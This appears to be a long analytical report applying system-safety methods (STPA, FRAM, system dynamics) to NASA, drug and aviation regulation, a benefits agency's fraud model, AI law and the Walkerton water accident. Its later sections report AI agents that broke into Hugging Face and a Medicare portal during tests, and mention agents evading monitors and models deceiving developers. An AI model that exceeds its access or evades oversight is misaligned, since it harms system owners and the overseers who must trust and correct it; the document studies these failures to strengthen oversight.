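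The researchers tried this on NASA's plans to return to the Moon. They interviewed 44 people over three months and used public data on budgets and staff. When experts disagreed about a value, the researchers varied it to see how much it affected the results. Leveson and colleagues report that trying to speed up development shortened the simulated schedule by less than 2%, because haste led to more rework, and made the resulting design much less safe. Early attention to safety saved time and money. This surprised NASA's managers, who found the analysis compelling. The result depends on how much rework the modellers assumed haste would cause, so another organisation would need its own figures before relying on it.

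### Simulating NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The MIT group that had listed 250 risks of NASA's new technical authority also simulated how the authority might fare over the years. They wanted to know which risks NASA should watch. Their simulation had nine connected parts:

| Part | Some of its variables |
|---|---|
| Risk | Incidents and accidents, quality of inspections |
| Safety resources | Budget pressure, schedule pressure, priority of safety |
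| Safety knowledge and staffing | Number and experience of staff, share of work contracted out |
| Shuttle ageing and maintenance | Age of the shuttles, repairs and upgrades |
| Launch rate | Management's expectations, delays, backlog of launches |
| Safety efforts | Quality of safety processes, ability to oversee contractors |
| Learning from incidents | Share of problems reported, fear of reporting, waivers |
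| Perceived success | Number of successful launches, recent accidents |
| Technical authority | Credibility, power, workload, ability to attract good staff |

The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. The runs fell into two main patterns.

In more than 75% of them, the authority succeeded. Its effectiveness and credibility quickly peaked, then slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. The decline levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other pattern, the authority also started well but soon lost support, staff or resources. Once its credibility fell past a tipping point, the feedback loops that had strengthened it began to weaken it. Accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but the authority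 had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers so that the shuttles could keep flying.

Waivers piled up only when risk was already rising fast, so an observer who treated their accumulation as a warning sign, as people often do, would notice the trouble late.

The number of incidents under investigation was an earlier warning sign. At first, the authority's staff could keep up with new incidents by investigating faster. When they reached their limit, they cut corners, their fixes got worse, and more incidents followed. The researchers noted that the number stays low if nobody tells the investigators about problems, so they suggested checking it against NASA's separate records of technical problems.

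They thought the health of the authority itself might be the best early sign, but nobody can measure its credibility directly. They proposed watching instead whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. NASA could track who applied, who left, and how good the replacements were.

The simulation also highlighted a flaw in the authority's design. The warrant holders, who made its technical decisions, had their own budgets and reported outside the shuttle programme. But the "trusted agents" who helped them still worked on shuttle projects, so schedule pressure could reach the authority through them. The authority's performance also depended heavily on safety analyses by people outside it.

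### What the simulated numbers can support

Credibility and fear of reporting have no units, so the modellers have to choose a starting value for each and an equation for how it changes. They also have to decide, for example, how quickly success makes people complacent. Dulac and colleagues could use interviews, accident reports, books and Leveson's long experience with NASA to model the shuttle programme. For the new authority, they had its implementation plan and their own knowledge of the agency. They checked that each part of the simulation behaved sensibly, but left much of the work of validating such models for later.

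The share of successful runs could have been quite different with a less favourable starting point, or a range of 50% instead of 30%, so the 75% is not the probability that the authority would succeed. The simulated dates are even less meaningful. In one successful run, a serious accident or incident happened around month 850, after about 70 years, but the real shuttles flew for only 30.

Varying the settings also doesn't test the equations, so if the modellers left out an important loop, all 200 runs lack it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a separate attempt to simulate drift, reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described. This shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift in a simulation, but not that they caused it in any particular organisation.

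Such models are better for comparisons. If waivers lag behind risk in every run, whatever the settings, NASA has a decent reason to look for another indicator. A model can also show that a tipping point is possible. In an earlier simulation by Dulac and colleagues, NASA could contract out more and more work with little change in risk, until it could no longer oversee its contractors and risk rose steeply. Managers can learn from this that a good record so far doesn't make contracting out more work harmless, though they can't use it to work out how much is safe.

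Leveson has since written that the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, documented a gradual weakening of the real authority. That fits the researchers' worry, but testing their indicators would require checking whether recruitment got worse or investigations piled up before the authority weakened.

### When reported incidents fall

Few organisations will spend months building a simulation. Marais and Leveson offer a cheaper tool, a set of archetypes, which are small diagrams of loops that have often contributed to accidents. One of them starts with a scheme to make staff more careful:

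1. Managers reward the employees with the best safety records, meaning the fewest reported incidents.
2. Employees stop reporting small accidents and near misses.
3. The number of reports falls, and managers believe the workplace has become safer.
4. Managers see less need for safety work and also know less about what goes wrong.
5. Actual safety gets worse, while the reports still look good.

The remedy is to encourage people to report incidents instead of rewarding them for having none. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the Californian construction industry in which reporting schemes had made safety worse. They also mention that reports of near-collisions tripled when the US aviation regulator gave pilots immunity from prosecution, and fell to a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. The actual number of near-collisions is unlikely to have changed that much.

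The same could happen in a hospital that ranks its departments by how few errors they report in notes written by a language model. A department could improve its rank by checking the notes less carefully.

Marais and Leveson call archetypes approximations, and after an accident it is easy to find one that seems to fit. An analyst who wants to use this archetype before an accident should look for evidence of each step, such as whether bonuses depend on the number of reports and whether an independent check of a hundred notes finds errors that nobody reported. If the check finds no unreported errors, the low number of reports may mean that there are few errors.

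### Policies that loosen several safeguards at once

Carlucci and colleagues used Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for drift in their generic AI developer, whose staff use an AI agent to write code. With FRAM, an analyst describes an organisation's activities and how the result of one affects the others, then asks how ordinary variations in those activities could combine to cause harm even if every control works as designed.

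Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities. Four are everyday activities: developers give the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors look for suspicious behaviour. The other two are providing the computing infrastructure and setting policies. Policies affect all four everyday activities because they determine the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds.

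Over months, staff may grant more exceptions to the permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements may stay the same while the agent produces far more code. Each choice can be reasonable, but they all come from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and growing trust in the agent, so they tend to weaken the safeguards together.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has four safeguards that each miss one problem in ten, independently of one another. One problem in 10,000 then gets past all four. If a looser policy makes each safeguard miss two in ten, 16 in 10,000 get through. If the safeguards also start to miss the same problems, up to 2,000 in 10,000 could get through. A manager who looks at each safeguard separately would see only that it has become somewhat less strict. The same researchers found that developers' published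 frameworks do not identify who maintains several of these policies, and this risk makes that gap more important.

A model upgrade can weaken oversight much faster. The new model may behave differently as soon as it is in use, while the monitors are still set for the old one. This mismatch is especially likely if a company lets staff use the new model before testing is finished or the monitors are updated. But an upgrade happens on a known date, so the company can require new monitor settings before the switch.

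In another pattern, the agent gradually changes the standard by which people judge it. As it writes more of the company's tests and documentation, reviewers come to regard any systematic bias it has as normal.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether such drift is happening at any developer, because they had no operational data. FRAM calls for watching how people actually do their jobs, but the researchers had only public documents, which mostly describe how the work should go. They also note that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They dropped two other patterns, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

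Developers have the data to check the main pattern themselves. They could count their exceptions and see how old they are, compare the amount of AI-written code with the time reviewers have, and measure how long people take to intervene after an alert.

### Writing down assumptions

Many companies watch general signs of trouble, such as maintenance backlogs, minor incidents or surveys of staff attitudes. Leveson doubts that these signs work well, because they leave out what is specific to each organisation. She proposes watching the assumptions that an organisation's own safeguards depend on. The idea comes from RAND, a research institute that developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s.

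When two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, several such assumptions were false. Two air traffic controllers should have been on duty, but the Swiss control centre had been leaving one alone at night for some time. The airline should have trained its pilots to follow the aircraft's collision warning system when a controller contradicted it, but had not. A check could have found both problems before the accident.

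An organisation can learn that a safety assumption is false and still fail to act on it. Engineers at one chemical company classified a catalyst as harmless in the 1970s. Its composition changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions involving it. The designers of the next plant still treated it as harmless, and that plant had a serious accident too. Leveson therefore wants organisations to record each assumption together with how and when they will check it and what they will do if it is false.

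The benefits agency assumes that its caseworkers have time to disagree with the fraud model. Suppose they need half an hour to check a flag, and another half hour to write down their reasons if they think it is wrong. They have 1,800 hours a quarter to do both. The model produces 2,500 flags a quarter, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the caseworkers contest 800 of these. Checking takes 1,250 hours and contesting takes 400, or 1,650 in total, so the assumption holds.

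Now the agency extends the model to another benefit, and the number of flags rises to 3,200, of which 1,280 are wrong. Checking the flags takes 1,600 hours, which leaves 200 to contest the wrong ones, enough for only 400. The other 880 people lose their payments by mistake, which exceeds the agency's limit of 700. No backlog builds up, because agreeing with the model is quicker than disagreeing with it, so a manager who watched only the backlog would think the caseworkers were coping.

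A better check is to mix 50 invented files with wrong flags into the caseworkers' queue each month. If they still contest 80% of wrong flags, they should catch about 40. The agency's record could look like this:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Caseworkers have time to check every flag and contest the wrong ones |
| Sign that it is false | They contest fewer than 35 of the 50 test files |
| When to check | Every month, and before any upgrade or extension of the model |
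| Who checks | The agency's auditors |
| Response | Flags no longer stop payments until the result is back to normal |

With 50 files, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the caseworkers' success rate fell to 60%, the test would detect it within a month about 90% of the time. At that rate and the original number of flags, 400 people a quarter would be losing payments by mistake, so the warning would come before the agency reached its limit. The test files take about 135 hours a quarter. The auditors should also include some files with correct flags, or caseworkers could pass by contesting every flag.

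Leveson calls an event that should trigger a check a "signpost". Extending the model is one, and the agency could do the check without the test files. If it worked out the hours beforehand, it would find that contesting 80% of the wrong flags takes 2,112 hours and that the team has 1,800.

Agreeing on the response early helps because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that the people who check and respond may need to be independent of the managers under pressure. At the agency, the head of data may want the extension to succeed and could easily decide that 33 out of 50 was just a bad month.

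An organisation can have hundreds of such assumptions and can't check them all every month. Leveson's first choice is to enforce them through the system's design where possible. The agency could limit the model to about 2,700 flags a quarter, roughly what its caseworkers can handle. It would then need to check only occasionally whether half an hour per flag is still enough.

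## Regulators as part of the system analysed

The benefits agency could send its record of assumptions to a regulator, whose staff would judge whether the checks on the fraud model are good enough. Regulators usually encounter STPA this way, by reading someone else's analysis. But an analyst can also treat the regulator as a controller, like the board or the caseworkers, and ask how its decisions could lead to a hazard.

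A regulator's mistakes spread further than a board's. If a regulator accepts overall accuracy as proof that a fraud model works, as the agency's board did, every agency it oversees can make the same mistake with official approval. The regulator is also further from the harm, because it can't remove a flag from a claim itself. It has to act on the board, which acts on the staff, and each step takes time. The analysis is also for a different reader, either the regulator itself or the legislature that sets its mandate and budget.

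### What regulators can do and what they can know

Most of what regulators do falls under four kinds of control action. The examples in the last column concern fraud models at benefits agencies.

| Control action | Feedback it relies on | A typical unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Make or change a rule | Incident reports, research, complaints | The regulator still requires only one review a year after agencies have begun to update their models every month |
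| Approve a system | The applicant's tests and safety analysis | The regulator approves a model when the tests cover only an earlier version |
| Inspect or audit | Records, interviews, what inspectors see | The regulator checks only documents while staff skip the procedures described in them |
| Fine, or order a suspension | Inspection results, complaints, court cases | The regulator imposes a fine that is smaller than what the agency saves by breaking the rule |

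An approval is the easiest of these to analyse, because it has a date and a document, while rules are harder. Rules often come too late, but they can also come too early. If a rule prescribes a particular test before anyone knows which tests work, agencies may pay for the wrong one and stop looking for a better one.

Most of the feedback in the middle column comes from the organisation that the regulator is supposed to control. The agency runs the tests, writes the incident reports and often knows when inspectors will arrive. Complaints are an exception, but people can complain only about harm they notice, and a claimant may never learn that a model flagged her. For each feedback arrow, the analyst should note who could withhold or shape the information, and whether another source would reveal it.

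Inspections give a regulator first-hand information, but only about the places its inspectors reach. Suppose a regulator oversees 4,000 organisations and can inspect 200 a year. Each organisation can expect an inspection every 20 years. If skipping the checks on a model saves €100,000 a year, the fine must exceed €2 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If inspectors notice only half of the violations, the fine must exceed €4 million.

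This problem has occurred in other fields, including building safety in England. Chatzimichailidou and colleagues cite the 2018 Hackitt report, which found that regulators often did not pursue enforcement where it was necessary, and that when they did, the penalties were too small to deter anyone. A control structure drawn from the law would still have shown fines as a control action, but neither of these weaknesses.

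### Vioxx and the Food and Drug Administration

In May 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, a painkiller from the drug company Merck. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it seemed to cause heart attacks and strokes in people who took high doses for a long time. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, linked it to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths. Matthieu Couturier, then a student at MIT, analysed the case with STAMP, and Leveson summarises the work in *Engineering a Safer World*. The analysis uses three hazards, slightly reworded here:

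- H-1: An unsafe drug reaches the public.
- H-2: People take drugs in an unsafe way.
- H-3: Patients do not get an effective treatment that they need.

H-3 makes the regulator's job different from most engineering problems. Not launching a missile is usually safe, but a patient can die because a regulator refused or delayed a drug. Refusing when in doubt is therefore not a safe default. The same applies to a regulator deciding whether to approve an AI model that finds tumours doctors miss.

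The control structure contains far more than the regulator. These are some of the controllers and their duties:

| Controller | Some of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Congress | Pass drug safety laws, give the FDA enough money to act independently |
| Office of New Drugs, FDA | Approve drugs without needless delay, set their labels, require later studies, remove unsafe drugs |
| Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, FDA | Analyse reports of harm, recommend what to do |
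| Marketing division, FDA | Check that advertisements are accurate and balanced |
| Drug companies | Test drugs, tell the FDA about new risks, withdraw unsafe drugs |
| Doctors | Weigh the risks for each patient, report harm |

Couturier traced each safety requirement to the controllers responsible for it, as the MIT group had done for NASA. He found no obvious gap, as every requirement had at least one owner, and Leveson writes that the structure looks strong as designed. Checking that each duty has an owner is not enough to judge a regulatory system.

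The problem was overlapping or conflicting duties. The FDA, drug companies and doctors all had to watch for harmful effects of drugs on the market, so each could leave the job to the others.

Inside the FDA, the Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided whether to remove them from the market. Removing a drug could damage the office's reputation, because the office had approved it. The surveillance office had no such stake and was the most likely to see a problem, since it analysed the reports of harm, but it could only recommend a removal. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, also found that the two offices had unequal resources.

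The FDA also depended on the companies for money. Since 1992, drug companies had paid fees towards the cost of approving new drugs, and in return the FDA agreed to meet targets for how fast it reviewed them. The number of staff reviewing applications grew by 77% between 1993 and 2002. By 2004, fees provided more than half of the funding for the FDA's drug centre, and some scientists and regulators feared that the FDA had started to treat the companies as its clients. Leveson, Couturier and colleagues argue in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety* that the fees gave the Office of New Drugs a reason to keep profitable drugs on the market.

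Critics call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In this account, the regulator's budget is enough to create pressure to do so, even if nobody takes a bribe. But the fees also paid for the reviewers who shortened the wait for new drugs, which reduces H-3. An analyst who recommends abolishing the fees has to say who would pay these reviewers instead.

Another conflict came from a rule meant to improve feedback. Companies must give the FDA all the information they have about harmful effects. As Leveson and colleagues point out, this gives companies a reason to avoid studies that might find such effects.

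In March 2000, Merck announced that in a trial against an older painkiller, naproxen, its own painkiller Vioxx had caused fewer digestive problems but doubled the risk of cardiovascular ones. Merck's explanation for the cardiovascular difference was that naproxen protected the heart. A trial against a placebo could have settled whether this was true, but the FDA never ordered one. It recommended an animal study, which nobody carried out. The agency changed Vioxx's label in April 2002, 25 months after Merck's announcement.

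The answer, which was the regulator's most important piece of feedback, eventually came from a trial that Merck had started in order to expand the market for Vioxx by showing that it also worked against bowel polyps. That trial did include a placebo group, and after eighteen months of use, patients on Vioxx had nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke.

The FDA also received some information late. The published results of the naproxen trial included 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. Merck told the FDA about the other three in October 2000, and later argued that they had happened after the trial ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes concern in Congress that manufacturers had not told the FDA and the public enough about such risks, and that the FDA had not been open enough either.

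With these facts, an analyst can write entries for the regulator as for a board, without knowing the outcome. One might be "The Office of New Drugs does not require a placebo trial while a doubled heart risk has two possible explanations [H-1]." Another could be "The Office of New Drugs removes a painkiller while some patients have no other treatment they can tolerate [H-3]."

Couturier also diagrammed the feedback loops that affected Vioxx prescriptions. Sales pay for advertising, which brings in more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should slow this growth, but they take time to appear. By the time anyone discovered the first severe side effects, doctors had written millions of prescriptions. Experts from drug companies, the FDA, medicine and universities reviewed the diagrams. The researchers could not check the full model against data, because much of the data was secret or did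 not exist, so they used it to reason about pressures rather than to predict numbers.

### A redesign beyond the regulator

After the withdrawal, the Institute of Medicine proposed reforms and Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which gave the FDA new duties and powers. Couturier added both sets of changes to the diagrams and compared them with his own recommendations. He concluded that most of the new law would work as intended, but that a few changes might backfire and other needed changes were missing.

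He objected mainly that the reformers had redesigned only the FDA and left the companies' incentives and the pressures on doctors mostly unchanged. He expected those incentives and pressures to gradually weaken the improvements. His own recommendations covered nearly every controller in the structure. Some of the reformers he cites would even take drug testing away from the companies that sell the drugs.

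This argument is plausible, and only an analysis of the whole structure is likely to produce it. The evidence that he was right is weak, though. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* reports that, almost a decade after the withdrawal, critics thought the monitoring of approved drugs had not improved despite the new law. That fits his prediction, but a lack of money would be a simpler explanation. The National Academies committee had warned that the drug centre could not take on many new responsibilities without new funding.

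### When a company finds more than the regulator asked for

Aviation regulators found a similar problem with incentives when they tried STPA themselves. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the results of a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts (EASA and ANAC) and the UN's aviation agency (ICAO) tested the method with NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

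The participants first wrote down what worried them about current regulation and which questions a new method should answer. They then learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. Another team collected reports, which the participants had not seen, of what had gone wrong with these systems in service. At the end, everyone compared the STPA results, the original safety assessments and the real events.

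One of the systems was a program that shuts down an engine if it gets stuck at high thrust. This can keep an aircraft on the runway when the pilots abandon a take-off, but in flight the same command could be disastrous. The participants found several ways the program could shut down both engines. In one of them, no part failed, and a pilot only had to move the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

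vanHoudt and Thomas write in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* that the flaws exactly matched those behind two real events, in 2016 and 2018, in which the program stopped both engines of an aircraft. Neither event led to an accident, but after the second, maintenance staff could not find the problem because nothing had broken.

The participants' answers at the end were very favourable:

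| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will STPA produce important insights beyond current processes? | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does it address important gaps in current approaches? | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Should safety assessments include it? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Would it catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |

These percentages all fit a group of 16 people, in which one person is 6%. The answers are also the opinions of people who had just taken part in a project run by one of the STPA Handbook's two writers. The match with the real events is better evidence, because the participants did not know about those events. But the match concerns engine software, and nobody in this project used STPA to look for unsafe decisions by the FAA.

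Speaking about their own work, the participants observed that a company has little or no reason to share concerns it found with a stronger method than the regulator requires. Sharing them may lead to more questions and a longer certification, while a competitor that used the standard method and found nothing gets its approval sooner. Unlike drug companies, which have a reason not to run a study, such a company may run the analysis and keep the results to itself.

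An analyst would call this missing feedback caused by the regulator itself. The FAA's accepted methods determine what companies tell it, so it learns only what those methods can find about an aircraft. Asking companies to be more open would not change this. The participants suggested that regulators use STPA themselves when reviewing designs, publish guidance on how companies can submit STPA analyses, and start with pilot programmes. Regulators could also promise not to punish companies for problems they report early. The immunity for pilots had a similar purpose, and it increased the number of near-collisions reported.

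All of this requires people who know the method, and the FAA has few. Thomas and Van Houdt write that its staff lack both the experience to judge an STPA-based submission and clear criteria for doing so. The participants also described a problem most regulators would recognise, in which the required methods take a great deal of work and the technology gets more complex, but the regulators' resources do not grow. They said that "at least one of these needs to change."

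Chatzimichailidou and colleagues ask how anyone can regulate AI if people do not understand it or it constantly changes. They answer that regulators need as wide a range of expertise as AI systems demand, and rules as flexible as those systems. Getting the expertise is a matter of hiring and pay. Flexible rules are harder, because a company that has to prove it complied needs to know what the rule was at the time.

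### The loop around AI developers in December 2026

Few countries have a single regulator for AI. Different laws provide parts of the control loop around a large developer, and each part leaves something out.

| Law | What it adds to the loop | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Power to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines | Clear reach over models that a company has not released |
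| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Duties for organisations that supply or use AI in sensitive areas | The main duties do not apply yet |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Power to inspect a developer or stop a model |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Checks by auditors | Any audit before 2028 |

The European Commission has the strongest control actions. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks (large language models are an example), have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

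The Commission also gets feedback, because developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests. If a similar accident involved an unreleased model in Europe, the company and the Commission might first have to argue about whether the Act applied.

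The rules for high-risk uses matter more to organisations such as the benefits agency. The Act lists public authorities' decisions about benefits among these uses, so the rules would probably cover the fraud model if the agency were in the EU. The agency would have to keep logs, assign competent people to oversee the model, and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

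The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. An analyst could write an unsafe action for either delaying the duties or starting them before the standards exist. A delay means agencies use fraud models for longer without these duties, while an early start means they have to guess what counts as compliance and may produce documents instead of better checks. Data protection law applies in the meantime, but it was not written to address this hazard.

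California's SB 53 mainly supplies feedback. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Emergency Services can't order a developer to stop using a model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, whereas the European ceiling would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

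The definition of an incident also limits what California learns. It covers stolen model weights or a loss of control if they lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that enters a government server and hurts nobody would probably not count, although a regulator could learn from such incidents before somebody gets hurt.

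The 15 days start at discovery, so a company that rarely examines its logs also rarely has to report. The rule for drug companies has the same weakness. Audits could correct it if the auditors may choose which logs to examine. If they see only what the developer selects, or depend on the developer for their next contract, the audits recreate the problem of the FDA's fees.

Regulators can also each have only part of the information about a hazard. Suppose a European hospital builds a tool on a general-purpose model. The European Commission oversees the model's developer, and a national authority oversees the tool. If an update to the model makes the tool worse, the Commission may see no danger in the model as a whole, while the national authority may not know about the update. Somebody needs to be responsible for passing this information on, as when one air traffic controller hands over an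 aircraft to another.

### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent on questions about public spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. The date was 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November:

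| Stage, in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 |
| Until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September | 5 |

The warning came 83 days after the event, or 84 counting from the American date, and the portal stayed online for 88. No Australian agency had noticed anything. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

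Better monitoring of the agent would have saved the most time, though politicians mostly criticised OpenAI for being slow to report the break-in. A deadline like California's would have helped only a little. If OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August and had 15 days to report it, Services Australia would have learned of it on 27 August, two weeks sooner. Even a report on the day of discovery would have left up to 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

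OpenAI found the incident only because it searched old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is extending the search to tests going back to November 2025. A company that had not searched would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer, so a reporting law that does not account for this could punish the companies that search most thoroughly.

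Kwon gave two reasons for the 29-day delay. The company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, and its staff had treated the matter as a technical one to raise with their technical counterparts. Both reasons would make sense to a security engineer, who learns not to raise an alarm on incomplete information. They also explain why the company wrote to an inbox for public tips about security holes.

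Services Australia's security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox. The team confirmed the security hole on 15 September, rated the impact as low, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Before the institute knew, a member of the minister's staff had suggested briefing it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

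This inbox was a reasonable place to report a website vulnerability, and the team that read it could fix one. But that team had no authority over how OpenAI tests its agents, so it could not act on that hazard, and nobody had arranged for the email to go anywhere else. SB 53 would not have closed this gap either, because reports under the law go to authorities and it doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

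OpenAI says it has since changed its procedures. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not, and that the company will notify those affected even before it fully understands what happened. By OpenAI's own account, it told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, which is much faster than 83 days but is only one case.

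The committee has to take much else on trust. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further incidents on Australian websites, and Anthropic said it had found none in hundreds of millions of transcripts. Both companies searched their own records, and no Australian agency can repeat either search.

The government set up a taskforce to review whether government procedures suit incidents of this kind, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government is also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The Medicare timeline suggests that such a law should require developers to monitor their agents during tests and to report break-ins, including those that injure nobody. Each report should go both to the owner of the affected system and to a body that can order changes to the tests,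 and someone should have to confirm that they have read it.

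## Governments, parliaments and the public as part of the system

Only a parliament can pass a law that makes AI developers report break-ins, but it may pass the law years too late or without funding its enforcement. An analyst can treat both failures as unsafe control actions, like a board's late decision to suspend a model. Leveson's group at MIT analysed a public water system this way long before anyone applied the method to AI.

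In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. More than 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. The manager of the town's water utility had been running another well without chlorine, and he hid a bad test result from health officials. At the public inquiry, the provincial government argued that he and the utility were solely responsible.

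Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, traced the Walkerton water accident up to the provincial government, which is at the top of their control structure. The government controls three ministries through budgets, laws and policies. One of them, the Ministry of the Environment, approves and inspects the towns' water systems. In Walkerton, elected commissioners set the utility's policies and the manager ran the wells.

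A new provincial government took office in 1995 and wanted less regulation. It continued budget cuts that had begun earlier and made several other changes:

| Decision | Kind of control action | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the environment ministry's budget by 42% and lay off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored, tested, inspected and enforced | Budget | Inspections |
| Close the government laboratories that tested towns' water | Statute | Reports of bad test results |
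| Tell ministry staff not to enforce dozens of environmental laws | Policy | Penalties |
| Bar people from suing over the environment minister's failure to apply environmental rules | Statute | Claims in court |

A statute can be unsafe because of what it leaves unchanged, as happened with the laboratories. Under a ministry guideline, laboratories were supposed to report bad results to the ministry and the local health officer. That was enough while the government ran the laboratories. Private ones took over in 1996, but nobody made the duty to report legally binding. The health minister asked for such a law in 1997, and the environment minister declined to propose one. The laboratory that found the bacteria in May 2000 didn't know about the guideline and considered its results confidential, so it told only the manager. An analyst in 1996 could have written, "The province closes its laboratories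 while only a guideline requires anyone to report bad results."

The government had plenty of feedback. The provincial ombudsman reported that the cuts had left the government unable to provide services it was supposed to deliver. The provincial auditor criticised the ministry's monitoring of groundwater. In 1998, Walkerton's council wrote to the premier asking the province to resume its own water tests, and got no reply. In January 2000, the ministry's own staff warned that bad test results were no longer guaranteed to reach the authorities.

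Leveson and colleagues attribute the inaction partly to the leaders' mental model, which became less accurate as monitoring shrank. But there were so many warnings that a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The one warning that did get a response came in 1997, when senior officials wrote that the cuts could expose the ministry to lawsuits. The government passed the law that barred such suits, which protected it from a loss of its own but did not reduce the danger to the public.

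The analysis doesn't explain why the government wanted the cuts. The system dynamics model treats the pressure to shrink budgets and reduce red tape as an external input, so it can show how political decisions affected the water system but not how politicians reached them.

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, also used STPA to design a safer water system for Ontario by asking what each controller has to know. The ministry needs the test results, which the laboratories could send either through the utility or directly. Sending them directly is safer because the utility can't falsify them before they reach the ministry. This also works with private laboratories, so the province could have privatised testing and still received the reports. Leveson thinks there is a good argument that such a structure would have prevented the accident, although she designed it with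 knowledge of what had happened. She adds that managers who refuse to manage risk will sabotage any effort to manage it.

### What a parliament can do

For the US Congress and NASA, Leveson lists control actions of a similar kind: Congress approves the appointment of NASA's head, sets its budget, and passes laws that affect its work. A law can also give a public body its mandate, meaning what the body has to do and what powers it has. For the benefits agency with the fraud model, a parliament could go wrong in these ways:

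| Control action | An unsafe example |
|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament requires error figures only for models that agencies buy from now on, while a faulty older model stays in use |
| Mandate | Parliament makes a regulator responsible for fraud models but gives it no right to see the agencies' data |
| Budget | Parliament pays for the fraud model but not for enough caseworkers to check its flags |
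| Appointment | Parliament leaves the post of ombudsman empty for a year while complaints about the model rise |

The first example has a parallel in Ontario. In 1994, the province's drinking water guidelines began to require continuous chlorine monitoring at wells like Walkerton's, but nobody was required to find out which existing wells needed it. According to Leveson and colleagues, automatic monitors and shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths in Walkerton.

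A parliament is usually too slow to stop a system that has already gone wrong. At the benefits agency, each quarter of delay meant another 500 people wrongly flagged, so waiting 18 months for a law that forced a suspension would mean 3,000. A parliament would do better to decide in advance who has the authority to suspend a model.

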